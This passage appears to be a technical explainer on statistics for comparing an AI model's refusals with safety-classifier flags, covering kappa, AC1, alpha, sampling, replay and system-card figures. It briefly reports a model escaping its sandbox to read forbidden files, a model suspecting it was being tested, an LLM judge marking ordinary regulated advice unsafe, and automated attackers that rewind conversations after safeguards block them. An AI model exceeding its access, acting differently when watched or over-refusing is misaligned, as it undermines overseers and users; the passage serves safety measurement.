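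Statisticians still disagree about whether the prevalence paradox is a fault in kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises two positions. Gwet argues that kappa's chance term treats every verdict as if the judge had given it at random, which he finds unacceptable. Kraemer and colleagues reply that any measure has difficulty reaching high reliability when the subjects are nearly all alike. Their point applies well to ordinary traffic, because if 99.5% of requests are recipes, emails and homework, agreement on them is little evidence of whether either layer can recognise a dangerous request.

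### AC1 and its critics

Gwet assumes that judges know the right answer for most cases and guess on the rest. Agreement counts as chance only if at least one judge guessed, in which case two verdicts match half the time. Chance agreement is therefore half the probability that someone guessed. Nobody can observe that probability, so Gwet estimates it from the split of verdicts, treating a more even split as a sign of more guessing. His estimate is 4p(1 − p), and half of that is the chance term in AC1. For the invented layers, the estimate implies that guessing affected 1.4% of requests.

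Gwet tested the idea with simulated judges who guessed 5% or 20% of the time, on data where 95% of cases belonged to one class. AC1 came within about 2% of the true reliability on average, while kappa fell short by 32% to 60%. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* also favours AC1, but it uses the G index as its benchmark. With two classes, G equals prevalence-adjusted kappa, so the paper judged the other statistics against one that ignores prevalence.

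Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, make a similar objection to the simulation. Gwet defined the "true" reliability within the same guessing model that produced AC1, so they find it unsurprising that AC1 came closest to it. They also note that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two unrelated judges *disagree*. AC1 therefore subtracts an expected disagreement from an observed agreement, and for a fixed raw agreement it rises as the classes become more unbalanced. In their example, where two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and agree as little as those rates permit, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

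The table below compares the invented layers with three alternatives: an accidentally disabled classifier, two unrelated layers with the original objection rates, and two layers with as much overlap as those rates allow.

| | Invented layers | Classifier off | Unrelated layers | Maximum overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both object | 150 | 0 | 1.2 | 300 |
| Raw agreement | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
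| Kappa | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.857 |
| Positive agreement | 0.43 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.857 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| AC1 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

Switching the classifier off leaves AC1 and prevalence-adjusted kappa unchanged to three decimals. The 150 cases where both the model and the classifier objected become disagreements, but the 150 that only the classifier flagged become agreements, so the number of disagreements stays at 400. The B-statistic, which Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend in place of kappa, also stays the same, at 0.996. It divides the sum of the squared agreement cells by the sum of the products of matching row and column totals.

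Gwet's example of the paradox has the same weakness. Two raters sort 125 people into "+" and "−". They agree on "+" for 118 people and never agree on a "−", although one of them uses it twice and the other five times. Gwet expects such raters to count as highly reliable, and his formula gives an AC1 of 0.94. That may be reasonable if the "−" verdicts are recording errors, but not if "−" means "this request is about a weapon", because then the raters never agree on the requests that matter.

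Menzner and Leidner (2026) are more neutral in *Multi-Label Agreement* and present no coefficient as the correct one. They note that AC1 and prevalence-adjusted kappa can both be positive for independent judges, but regard this as a property of the models behind the coefficients. The choice of statistic depends largely on whether confirming that nothing is wrong is valuable in itself. Aircraft engineers leave almost every box on a defect checklist empty, and each empty box means that somebody checked for that defect. A classifier does much less when it allows a request for a recipe. Kappa or positive agreement is therefore the better main statistic for comparing two safety layers. Anyone interested in the allowed requests can also report negative agreement, which is easier to interpret than AC1.

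### Several judges, missing verdicts and graded labels

Kappa in its basic form needs exactly two judges and a verdict from each on every request. Real logs often contain a third judge, such as a human reviewer, who saw only some of the requests. Krippendorff's alpha handles this by comparing observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here is a small example, in which 1 is an objection, 0 is none and a dash marks a missing verdict:

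| Request | Model | Classifier | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 0 | – | – |

The calculation excludes request 5 because it has only one verdict. That leaves ten verdicts, four of them objections. D_o is the average, across these verdicts, of the share of other verdicts on the same request that differ from the given one. Only the two verdicts on request 2 differ from each other, so D_o is 2/10, or 0.2. D_e is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the ten differ, which is 2 × (4/10) × (6/9) = 0.533. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.533 = 0.625.

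Alpha is 0.43 on the table of 100,000 requests, the same as kappa to two decimals. The two differ more when the judges object at very different rates, because alpha pools all the verdicts into one overall rate and treats a difference between the judges' rates as disagreement. Alpha also does not correct for why verdicts are missing. If reviewers see mostly flagged requests, alpha measures agreement on that selection rather than on the traffic as a whole.

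When a classifier gives separate verdicts for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, someone also has to decide how to combine them. Menzner and Leidner show that pooling the categories produces a weighted average of their individual coefficients. With a chance term like alpha's, the weights are 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of requests a category covers, so a category that covers 1% of requests counts about ten times as much as one that covers 0.1%. A rare but severe category can therefore have almost no effect on the pooled coefficient. Adding categories that never apply also raises raw agreement without improving any verdict, so it is better to report the categories separately.

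Graded labels call for weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement according to its size:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (expected weighted disagreement)

Suppose two judges sort 200 requests into safe, dual-use and unsafe. They agree on 150 and are one step apart on the other 50. If one judge's totals are 120, 50 and 30 and the other's are 110, 60 and 30, chance would produce 80 one-step disagreements and 34.5 two-step disagreements. Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike and comes to 0.56. Linear weights count a one-step disagreement as half of a two-step one, which gives 1 − 25/74.5 = 0.66. Quadratic weights count it as a quarter, which gives 1 − 12.5/54.5 = 0.77. Because the weights change the result this much, analysts should choose them before they see the data.

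In *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, Cicchetti and Fleiss found by simulation that weighted kappa needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the number of grades in the scale. Weighting does not remove the prevalence paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports the paradox with both kinds of weights on quality ratings for legal texts, where most ratings fell into a single grade. The same two weighted kappas were 0.91 and 0.85 on counts that were well spread out.

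### Six language models as judges

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale how far raw and chance-corrected agreement can diverge in safety work. They did the study at Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The study used 356 prompts, of which 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whether to grant a loan. The other 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and political misuse. GPT-4o mini wrote a response to each, and Google Translate put every prompt and response into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six models then answered yes or no on six criteria: whether the response was a refusal, was safe, was helpful, gave an explanation, contained enough warnings and handled cultural details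 well. No human supplied correct answers, so the study measures consistency but not accuracy.

A consistent judge should give a response the same verdict in every language. These are the results for the refusal criterion:

| Judge | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.88% | 0.86 | 96.24% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | undefined | 96.12% | 0.91 |
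| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.37% | 0.16 | 93.70% | 0.86 |
| Command-A | 99.89% | 0.00 | 95.97% | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.78% | 0.67 | 99.35% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.89% | 0.00 | 98.36% | 0.96 |

Command-A and Gemma each had 99.89% raw agreement across languages on the advice prompts, but an alpha of 0.00. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that high raw agreement in such cases reflects how common one label is, not reliable judging. Each judge may have given exactly one "refused" verdict among its 1,800 on these prompts (300 responses in six languages), which would produce raw agreement of 99.89% and an alpha of exactly zero.

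If the same judge had also labelled one other response a refusal in all six languages, raw agreement would not have changed, but alpha would have risen to 0.86, the same as Gemini's. A single response can therefore make a judge look excellent instead of useless. The alpha of 0.00 is poor evidence that Command-A and Gemma recognise refusals badly, because there were almost no refusals on the advice prompts. On the violence prompts, where refusals were common, both scored above 0.9.

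The study also compared the judges with one another. For the English responses, the results were:

| Criterion | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.77% | 0.40 | 95.47% | 0.90 |
| Safety | 73.77% | −0.04 | 91.95% | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 90.14% | 0.19 | 90.19% | 0.78 |
| Warnings | 82.20% | 0.13 | 80.63% | 0.52 |
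| Explanation | 77.07% | 0.54 | 77.23% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.36% | 0.19 | 53.75% | 0.03 |

Raw agreement on helpfulness is practically the same for both kinds of prompt, but alpha is four times higher for the violence prompts. Results in the other languages were broadly similar, although the paper's figures for French and Farsi are identical on all six advice criteria, probably because of a copying error.

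The disagreement about the safety of advice, by contrast, is real. Haiku labeled most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, and it agreed with the other judges only 45% of the time. The judges' instructions list advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance could do damage, as an example of unsafe content, so Haiku may have applied the instructions more literally than the other judges did.

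Rewording a response could also change the verdict. The team had GPT-4o mini produce ten paraphrases of each advice response, some more formal and some more cautious. Command-A's safety verdicts on them matched 98.37% of the time, with an alpha of 0.08, while Haiku's matched 84.84%, with an alpha of 0.65. Haiku used both labels often, so its matches are more informative. In one translated case, Gemini judged a one-line credit score prediction safe in English but unsafe in Hindi, objecting in Hindi to the missing disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict.

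The six judges are older or smaller than the models developers would choose now, and one model wrote all the responses, so the rankings may not carry over to newer judges. The gap between raw agreement and alpha will recur wherever one label dominates.

### Testing whether one layer objects more often

Agreement statistics do not reveal which layer is stricter. McNemar's test does, using only the two disagreement cells. If the layers were equally inclined to object, their lone objections should be about equally common, apart from random variation. The test statistic is

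χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (250 − 150)² / 400 = 25

With one degree of freedom, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a value of 25 or more would occur by chance less than one time in a million. When b and c add up to less than about 25, an exact binomial test is safer.

The test does not measure overlap, since a and d do not enter the formula. Two layers that never objected to the same request could produce the same χ² of 25. A large χ² also does not mean a large difference. Here the model objects to 0.1 percentage points more of all requests than the classifier does, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.14. However, those 100 additional objections are a third more than the classifier's 300 flags. Both the absolute and the relative difference belong next to the test result.

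### Confidence intervals from whole conversations

The precision of the positive agreement estimate depends on the 550 requests that at least one layer refused or flagged, not on all 100,000. If those 550 were independent, the estimate's 95% interval would run from about 0.38 to 0.47.

Requests are rarely independent. A user who asks five questions about the same virus will often get the same pair of verdicts five times. In the extreme case, if the 550 requests come from 110 conversations with five identical pairs each, the interval widens to about 0.33 to 0.53. McNemar's χ² falls from 25 to 5, because the test then compares 50 conversations with one kind of disagreement against 30 with the other. The result is still significant at the 5% level, but the evidence is no longer overwhelming.

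A bootstrap over conversations accounts for the dependence between requests in the same conversation. The analyst randomly draws, with replacement, as many conversations as the original data contains, keeping every request in each one. The analyst then recomputes the statistics and repeats the process several thousand times. For each statistic, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If some users have many conversations, the analyst should draw users instead. The bootstrap needs only the four cell counts for each conversation, so it takes little compute even for large logs.

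Gwet's 2008 paper describes a related method, the jackknife, which leaves out one subject at a time and measures how much the coefficient changes. Leaving out whole conversations adapts it to this problem. Ready-made variance formulas need more caution. In Gwet's simulation with 20 subjects, the standard formula for kappa gave on average about a fifth of the true variance, though it was nearly right with 100 subjects. Gwet's later paper, *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, shows that the usual variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, a version for several judges, is invalid for confidence intervals, even though packages such as SPSS include it.

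If the sample contains no shared objections, no bootstrap resample will contain any either, so the interval for positive agreement will run from zero to zero. For independent cases, dividing three by the sample size gives a rough upper limit on the true share of objections that are shared. With no shared objections among 50 requests to which either layer objected, that share could still be as high as 6%.

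### Why labels such as "substantial" mislead

Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale by Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that the scale labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary.

On this scale, the invented layers agree moderately if the analyst uses kappa and almost perfectly if the analyst uses AC1. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning. Even with kappa, the judges with 95% accuracy in the earlier example would go from "almost perfect" to "slight" as harmful requests became rarer, without any change in their skill. The scale also doesn't account for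 kappa's maximum, which may be well below 1, and an interval from 0.38 to 0.47 covers both "fair" and "moderate".

A verbal scale also gives a kappa value the same label whatever the layers are for. A kappa of 0.43 would be alarming for two copies of one classifier but unremarkable for two layers that enforce different rules.

### What to report together

The four counts come first, because a reader can compute every two-judge statistic above from them. Each layer's objection rate and the difference between the rates come next, with McNemar's test. Positive agreement, with an interval from resampled conversations, is the most useful single summary when objections are rare. Kappa and its maximum make the result comparable with other studies, and alpha replaces kappa when there are more than two judges or some verdicts are missing. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient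 in advance. Otherwise, a developer could see the results and then pick 0.996 over 0.43. Menzner and Leidner also recommend adding at least one alternative as a sensitivity check, and AC1 is a reasonable choice for this.

For the invented model and classifier, in the extreme case where each conversation contains five identical pairs of decisions, a short report could read: "Of 100,000 requests, the model refused 400 and the classifier flagged 300, including 150 that the model also refused. Positive agreement was 0.43 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.53, computed by conversation). Kappa was 0.43, and the maximum possible at these rates was 0.857. Only the model refused in 50 conversations, and only the classifier flagged requests in 30 (McNemar's χ² = 5)."

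## Measuring agreement when one layer can stop the next

Every statistic above needs a verdict from both layers on each request, and a live system often produces only one. If a classifier stops the vaccine researcher's question before Fable replies, Fable gives no verdict on it. If Fable refuses, an output classifier reads a harmless refusal and passes it, so we can't tell from the log whether the classifier would have blocked an answer.

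### Which cells go missing

The invented table had 400 refusals and 300 flags, with 150 requests in both groups. Suppose the classifier runs first and blocks whatever it flags. The log then contains 300 blocked requests that never reached the model, 250 that the classifier passed and the model refused, and 99,450 that got through both. The analyst can't tell how many of the 300 the model would also have refused.

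Now suppose the model runs first and an output classifier checks its replies. Assume the classifier would flag answers to the same 300 requests. It receives answers to only 150 of them because the model refused the rest. This time the analyst can't tell how many of the 400 refused requests would have led to a flag if the model had answered them.

| Order of layers | Both object | Only the model refuses | Only the classifier flags | Neither objects | Kappas that fit the log |
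|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge everything | 150 | 250 | 150 | 99,450 | 0.43 |
| Classifier blocks first | part of 300 | 250 | part of 300 | 99,450 | about 0 to 0.70 |
| Model refuses first | part of 400 | part of 400 | 150 | 99,450 | about 0 to 0.84 |

When the classifier blocks first, the model's decisions on the blocked requests are missing, and a careless default for handling them can go unnoticed. Dropping the blocked requests gives a kappa of exactly 0, because the classifier passed everything that remains. Assuming the model would have refused every blocked request gives 0.70, and assuming it would have refused none of them gives a value just below 0.

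In a cascade the gap is much larger, as with the 94.5% of Sonnet 4.5 traffic that never reached the external classifier.

When an exchange classifier fires halfway through an answer, the log contains only part of that answer. The model hadn't refused yet, but it might have held back the dangerous part later. In Anthropic's tests of influence operations, Fable 5.1 helped with a campaign's legitimate messaging but declined to write a posting schedule that would have disguised the campaign's accounts as independent people. If a classifier had stopped the exchange after the messaging, the log would have looked like full compliance. Partial answers therefore need their own code when responses are labeled. On the Fable models, the log also doesn't show how the model would have handled later messages, because Opus writes the rest of the conversation after a flag.

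### Shadow deployment

A shadow deployment blocks nothing, so every exchange has both a reply from the model and a verdict from the classifier. After a month of shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Cunningham and colleagues had the data for a joint table of the two, but they published only the classifiers' rates. They ran the cascade as a whole, so the later stage still gave no verdict on exchanges that the earlier stage didn't pass on to it.

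Running a classifier in shadow mode, where it records its decisions without blocking anything, lets harmful answers reach users. A developer can accept this risk for a new classifier if an older one keeps blocking, but then the comparison leaves out whatever the older one blocks. A model's refusals can't be tested this way because a refusal is itself the reply. The only way to find out what the model would have answered is to generate a second reply.

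Blocking also changes what people ask next. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, an attacking model gets a signal when the safeguards block it, then rewinds the conversation and tries another approach, making up to 400 calls in all. Real attackers presumably do something similar, and frustrated researchers rephrase their questions. Shadow-mode traffic contains fewer of these second attempts, which are probably among the requests that layers disagree on most.

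### Replaying requests through each layer alone

A developer can instead run each logged request through the model alone and through the classifiers alone. Nobody outside sees the results, so the risk to the public is much smaller than in a shadow deployment.

The replay has to restore everything the layer originally received, including earlier messages, files and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages and measured how often its responses did not facilitate the harm. The rate was 94.67% through the API without a system prompt and 99.53% with the system prompt used on the claude.ai website, so harmful responses were about eleven times as common without it. A replay that left out the system prompt would produce many more cases in which the model answers a request that the classifier flags, and most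 of these additional conflicts would not occur on the website.

Replay works best for one message at a time. If the replayed model refuses where the logged model answered, the user's next message no longer fits the conversation. A message that follows a fallback has a similar problem, because the user wrote it in response to Opus.

The same model may also answer a request on one run and refuse it on the next. This rerun noise, a change of verdict when the same judge is given the same input and policy again, makes a single replay an unreliable record of what would have happened. It is better to run each request several times and store the share of refusals. The developer also needs to keep the classifier versions that were live at the time. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5.1 block less defensive security work than those it launched with Fable 5, so replaying June's requests through September's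 classifier would measure two layers that never ran together.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Anthropic took transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning and used a tool that translates a model's internal activations into text. In some, the model appeared to think that the environment was fake and that someone was testing whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic had picked them because they looked bad, so they can't show how common this is. Still, a replay should look as much like the original conversation as possible.

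### Generating the answers that the model withheld

Replay alone doesn't help with an output classifier, because the model will usually refuse again. The developer needs an answer for the classifier to judge, and can produce one in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the text from users.

One way to estimate the output classifier's missing verdict is to use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards and which developers keep for testing. It will answer nearly everything, but it may give more detail than the released model would, causing the classifier to flag more answers than it would in production. Another way is to sample the released model repeatedly until it answers. Those answers are closer to what users would have seen, but this method works only for requests that the model sometimes answers. Neither method recovers the exact verdict, so it is worth trying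 both on the same requests to see how much the results depend on the method.

Sandboxes also carry some risk when the model can use tools. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited a vulnerability in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. For many biology questions, the classifier needs only text, so the developer can leave the tools out.

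### The fallback model as a second opinion

When a flagged request falls back to another model, that model's response can substitute for the missing verdict without extra testing. In Anthropic's tests of the full Fable 5.1 system, flagged requests about biology and AI research went to Opus 5, and flagged requests about cybersecurity went to Opus 4.8. If Opus answers the vaccine question in full, a second model has treated it as acceptable. However, Opus's own classifiers can also block the reply, which leaves the verdict missing again.

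*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, shows how often a fallback model and a classifier can disagree. The testing company Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The article reports a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had not, and 55.56% when those questions counted as failures. The difference implies that Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.6% of the benchmark's questions after the safeguards had stopped them. Exam questions are harmless, so Fable 5 would probably have answered most of them too, but the scores don't measure that.

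Opus is an imperfect stand-in for Fable even on average. These are Anthropic's results for the two models without classifiers:

| Model and setting | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, API | 94.67% | 0% |
| Opus 5, API | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5, claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% |

Opus 5 handles harmful requests more safely than Fable 5.1 through the API but less safely on claude.ai. Substituting Opus's verdicts for Fable's would therefore probably overstate agreement with the classifier in one setting and understate it in the other. The fallback verdict belongs in a separate column, labeled with the model that gave it.

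Identifying which model answered can take work. When evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the software recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, not in the answer. The API returned a classifier flag as an outright refusal. An analyst who trusted that label would record the flag as the model's refusal and count the two as agreeing when only the classifier had given a verdict.

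Comparing requests with and without a fallback is misleading because the classifiers determine which requests fall back. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over. Opus may be weaker, but it also received a different mix of tasks, because the classifiers flagged science tasks in particular. The same selection would bias a comparison of refusal rates.

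### Limits on reading the traffic

Shadow deployment and replay both need records of what users wrote, and privacy rules restrict how long a developer can keep them and who may see them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required users to accept that it would keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, so it can't replay older requests through a new classifier. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests under this rule because it didn't want to expose its private questions.

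Large customers may get stricter terms. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* describes automated monitoring on the customers' own clouds, with analysis of some data where there is "substantial evidence" of misuse. If people review only suspicious exchanges, flags will be far more common in their sample than in all traffic, and they will never see harmful requests that every layer missed.

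However, software on the customer's cloud could record both verdicts and send the developer only the four cell counts for each conversation, without the text. The developer would then be unable to check the coding by hand. For one part of its classifier testing, Anthropic had a language model grade sampled traffic and combined the grades with a method that protects users' privacy. Any mistakes by that grader are hard to find unless somebody can read at least a few of the exchanges.

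### Sampling and weights

Replays and human reviews cost money, so analysts usually work with a sample. A simple random sample of 1,100 requests from the invented table would contain only about six with an objection. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the requests into groups and drawing a chosen number from each. An analyst might keep all 550 requests with an objection and draw 550 of the other 99,450.

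Calculating kappa directly from that sample gives the wrong answer:

| | All requests | Sample, unweighted | Sample, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both object | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Only the model refuses | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Only the classifier flags | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Neither objects | 99,450 | 550 | 99,450 |
| Raw agreement | 99.6% | 63.6% | 99.6% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Positive agreement | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

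Kappa falls to 0.17 although no verdict has changed. Half of the requests in the sample have an objection, so unrelated layers would object to the same request by chance much more often. The real layers' agreement therefore exceeds chance by less, which lowers kappa. Positive agreement stays the same because it ignores requests that neither layer objected to, and the analyst removed only requests of that kind.

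The remedy is to weight each request by the inverse of its chance of selection:

weight = requests in the group / requests drawn from the group

Each of the 550 requests without an objection gets a weight of 99,450 / 550, or about 181, and the others get 1. The weighted counts restore the original table. Positive agreement also needs weights if the analyst keeps different shares of the cells that contain objections, such as all the flags but only half the refusals.

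Sampling works particularly well when the classifier blocks first, because the model's verdict is unknown only for the small group of blocked requests. Suppose the developer replays a random 100 of the 300 blocked requests and the model refuses 50. Each replay represents 3 blocked requests, so the estimate for the "both" cell is 150, with a 95% interval from about 126 to 174 if the requests are independent. The possible range of kappa shrinks from 0–0.70 to roughly 0.37–0.48.

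The gap is much harder to fill in a cascade, where the second classifier's verdict is unknown for nearly all the traffic. If the developer runs that classifier on 550 of 99,450 passed requests and it flags one, that flag represents about 181 among all the passed requests. If it flags none, the rule of three from the previous section still allows about 540. On Sonnet 4.5, the final system flagged 50 queries in 100,000. To show that the external classifier would flag no more than another 50 among those the probe had passed, Cunningham and colleagues would have needed a random sample of about 5,700 such queries with no flags. A developer could run the classifier on that many queries with modest computing, but human reviewers would have a lot to read. Sampling more heavily just below the first classifier's threshold should find hidden flags sooner, as long as the estimate weights each group separately.

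### What separate rates reveal

Published evaluations often give a refusal rate and a flag rate but no joint table. If both rates cover the same requests, they fix the table's row and column totals, which limits the overlap. With 400 refusals and 300 flags among 100,000 requests, kappa could be anything from −0.003, if no request is both refused and flagged, to the maximum of 0.857 calculated earlier.

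Similar refusal rates are not evidence that two systems agree. Cunningham and colleagues report that their exchange classifier alone refused 0.038% of production traffic, and that the two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%. If both figures came from the same traffic, kappa between the two systems could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.97. Very different rates are more informative because they limit how high kappa can be. If a model refuses 400 requests and a classifier flags 5,000, at least 4,600 of the flags have no matching refusal, so kappa can't exceed 0.14.

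These limits apply only if both rates use the same unit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, which is too imprecise to compare with a refusal rate per request. If every session contained 20 messages, flags in 5% of sessions could mean that anywhere from 0.25% of messages (one in each affected session) to 5% (all messages in those sessions) were flagged.

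Benchmark totals can also hide how often classifiers flag a task. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic listed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in one table, and that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench because of cybersecurity safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Since the two products share their weights, this is close to a paired test with and without the classifiers. But the difference shows only the net loss, and the classifiers may have flagged many more tasks that the fallback model then solved. Only per-task results would show this.

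### The Fable 5.1 system card

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 evaluates refusals and classifiers separately. The refusal rates given earlier, 0% of benign prompts through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai, come from tests on 16 policy areas with the production classifiers turned off.

Anthropic also tested the cybersecurity classifiers on a set of harmful examples, where the share flagged reached the top of the scale, and measured how often they blocked two samples of real traffic. One sample consisted of attempts to find software vulnerabilities, drawn from traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had picked out. The other consisted of sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 that a language model had selected as purely defensive. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked fewer of these defensive sessions than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's.

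None of these results reports both refusals and flags for the same requests, so nobody can build a joint table from them or even calculate the limits on kappa, which require both rates on the same set. For the benign prompts, Anthropic would only have to add the classifiers' flag rate. If the model refused none of those prompts, every flag would be a lone flag, and that rate would complete the table. Kappa would then be zero or undefined, but readers would learn how often the classifiers stop a benign request that the model would answer.

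A joint table for the harmful prompts would need more than one extra rate. Anthropic reports harmless responses, which can include safe redirections as well as refusals. It also marked some replies as harmful when the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic would have to code the refusal and the content separately to build the table.

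The card contains strong evidence that one disagreement cell is large, the one where the model complies and the classifier flags. In a test based on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials, so it hadn't refused those. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1's classifiers "consistently fire" on all of its cyber capability tests. If they would have fired in every Firefox trial, at least 98% of the trials belong in this cell. These tasks were deliberately offensive, so the figure can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary traffic.

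Tests of the whole system don't measure this agreement either. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations with the classifiers and fallbacks switched on, but it reports average behaviour scores, not counts of verdicts. The investigating model also adapts to each reply, so two runs of one scenario can contain different requests. The security company Gray Swan attacked Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries and got useful information on two of them. Anthropic doesn't say whether the model or a classifier stopped the other 198. OpenAI's figures from SecureBio for GPT-6 Astra don't separate the two either, because they combine blocks with the model's own refusals.

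Anthropic has since released a newer version, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), follows the new system card's section numbers, and cybersecurity and harmful requests are still in separate sections. This layout doesn't rule out a joint table, but it doesn't suggest one either. To calculate kappa from that card or a later one, a reader would need refusals and flags counted on the same requests, because a table with only the two rates side by side would leave kappa as uncertain as before.

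## Shared errors and what agreement says about accuracy

A developer can't determine which layer is right from even a complete joint table. If Fable and its classifier both treat the vaccine researcher's question as acceptable, the request is counted in the same cell whether they both judged it correctly or both made the same mistake.

Disagreements say more about accuracy. When two layers apply the same policy, their verdicts can differ only if exactly one of them is wrong. The 400 disagreements in the invented table of 100,000 requests would therefore contain 400 errors, and every request that both layers misjudged would add two more:

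disagreement rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2J

Here e₁ and e₂ are the layers' error rates and J is the share of requests that both get wrong. The layers make at least one error for every request they disagree on, but they can also agree on every request and still make many errors, as two copies of a bad classifier would.

### Error correlation, given the true label

To measure shared errors, an analyst first separates the harmful requests from the benign ones, using their true labels. Each layer scores 1 for each harmful request it misses and 0 for each one it catches, and ρ is the correlation between the two layers' scores. The benign requests give a separate correlation for false alarms. Correlating verdicts across both groups together would not isolate shared errors, because accurate layers' verdicts correlate when they respond to the same harmful requests.

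Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for shared errors. For two layers with miss rates m₁ and m₂ it reads:

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests and the misses are independent, 1% get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises by 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5 percentage points, to 5.5%.

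The same formula applies to false alarms. If each layer wrongly flags 1% of benign requests, both flag 0.01% when the errors are independent and about 0.5% when their correlation is 0.5. A system that blocks a request when either layer flags it would therefore block 1.99% of benign requests in the first case and about 1.5% in the second.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
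| Harmful requests missed by both | 1% | 5.5% |
| Share of one layer's misses that the other catches | 90% | 45% |
| Benign requests blocked | 1.99% | about 1.5% |
| Raw agreement on harmful requests | 82% | 91% |
| Positive agreement, if 0.1% of requests are harmful | 0.08 | 0.54 |

The layers in both columns are equally accurate, but more than five times as many harmful requests get through in the right-hand column. Someone who took high agreement as a sign of quality would pick that column.

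When the miss rates differ, ρ can't reach 1. With rates of 10% and 5%, both layers can miss the same request in at most 5% of harmful requests, which caps ρ at 0.69. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report the correlation as a fraction of its maximum.

### Which disagreements are useful

When two layers disagree, one has either caught a harmful request that the other missed or blocked a benign request that the other would have allowed. A developer who lets either layer block should therefore want them to miss different harmful requests but wrongly block the same benign ones.

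When harmful requests are rare, most disagreements are over benign requests, so adding a second layer mostly adds wrong blocks. Among 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, the independent layers above would disagree on 18 harmful requests and about 1,978 benign ones. Adding the second layer to the first would catch nine more harmful requests and block 989 more benign ones, or about 110 wrong blocks per additional catch. At a correlation of 0.5, both increases halve, so the ratio stays the same. This ratio falls only if the misses are less correlated than the false alarms. Whether 110 is too many depends on what the missed requests could lead to.

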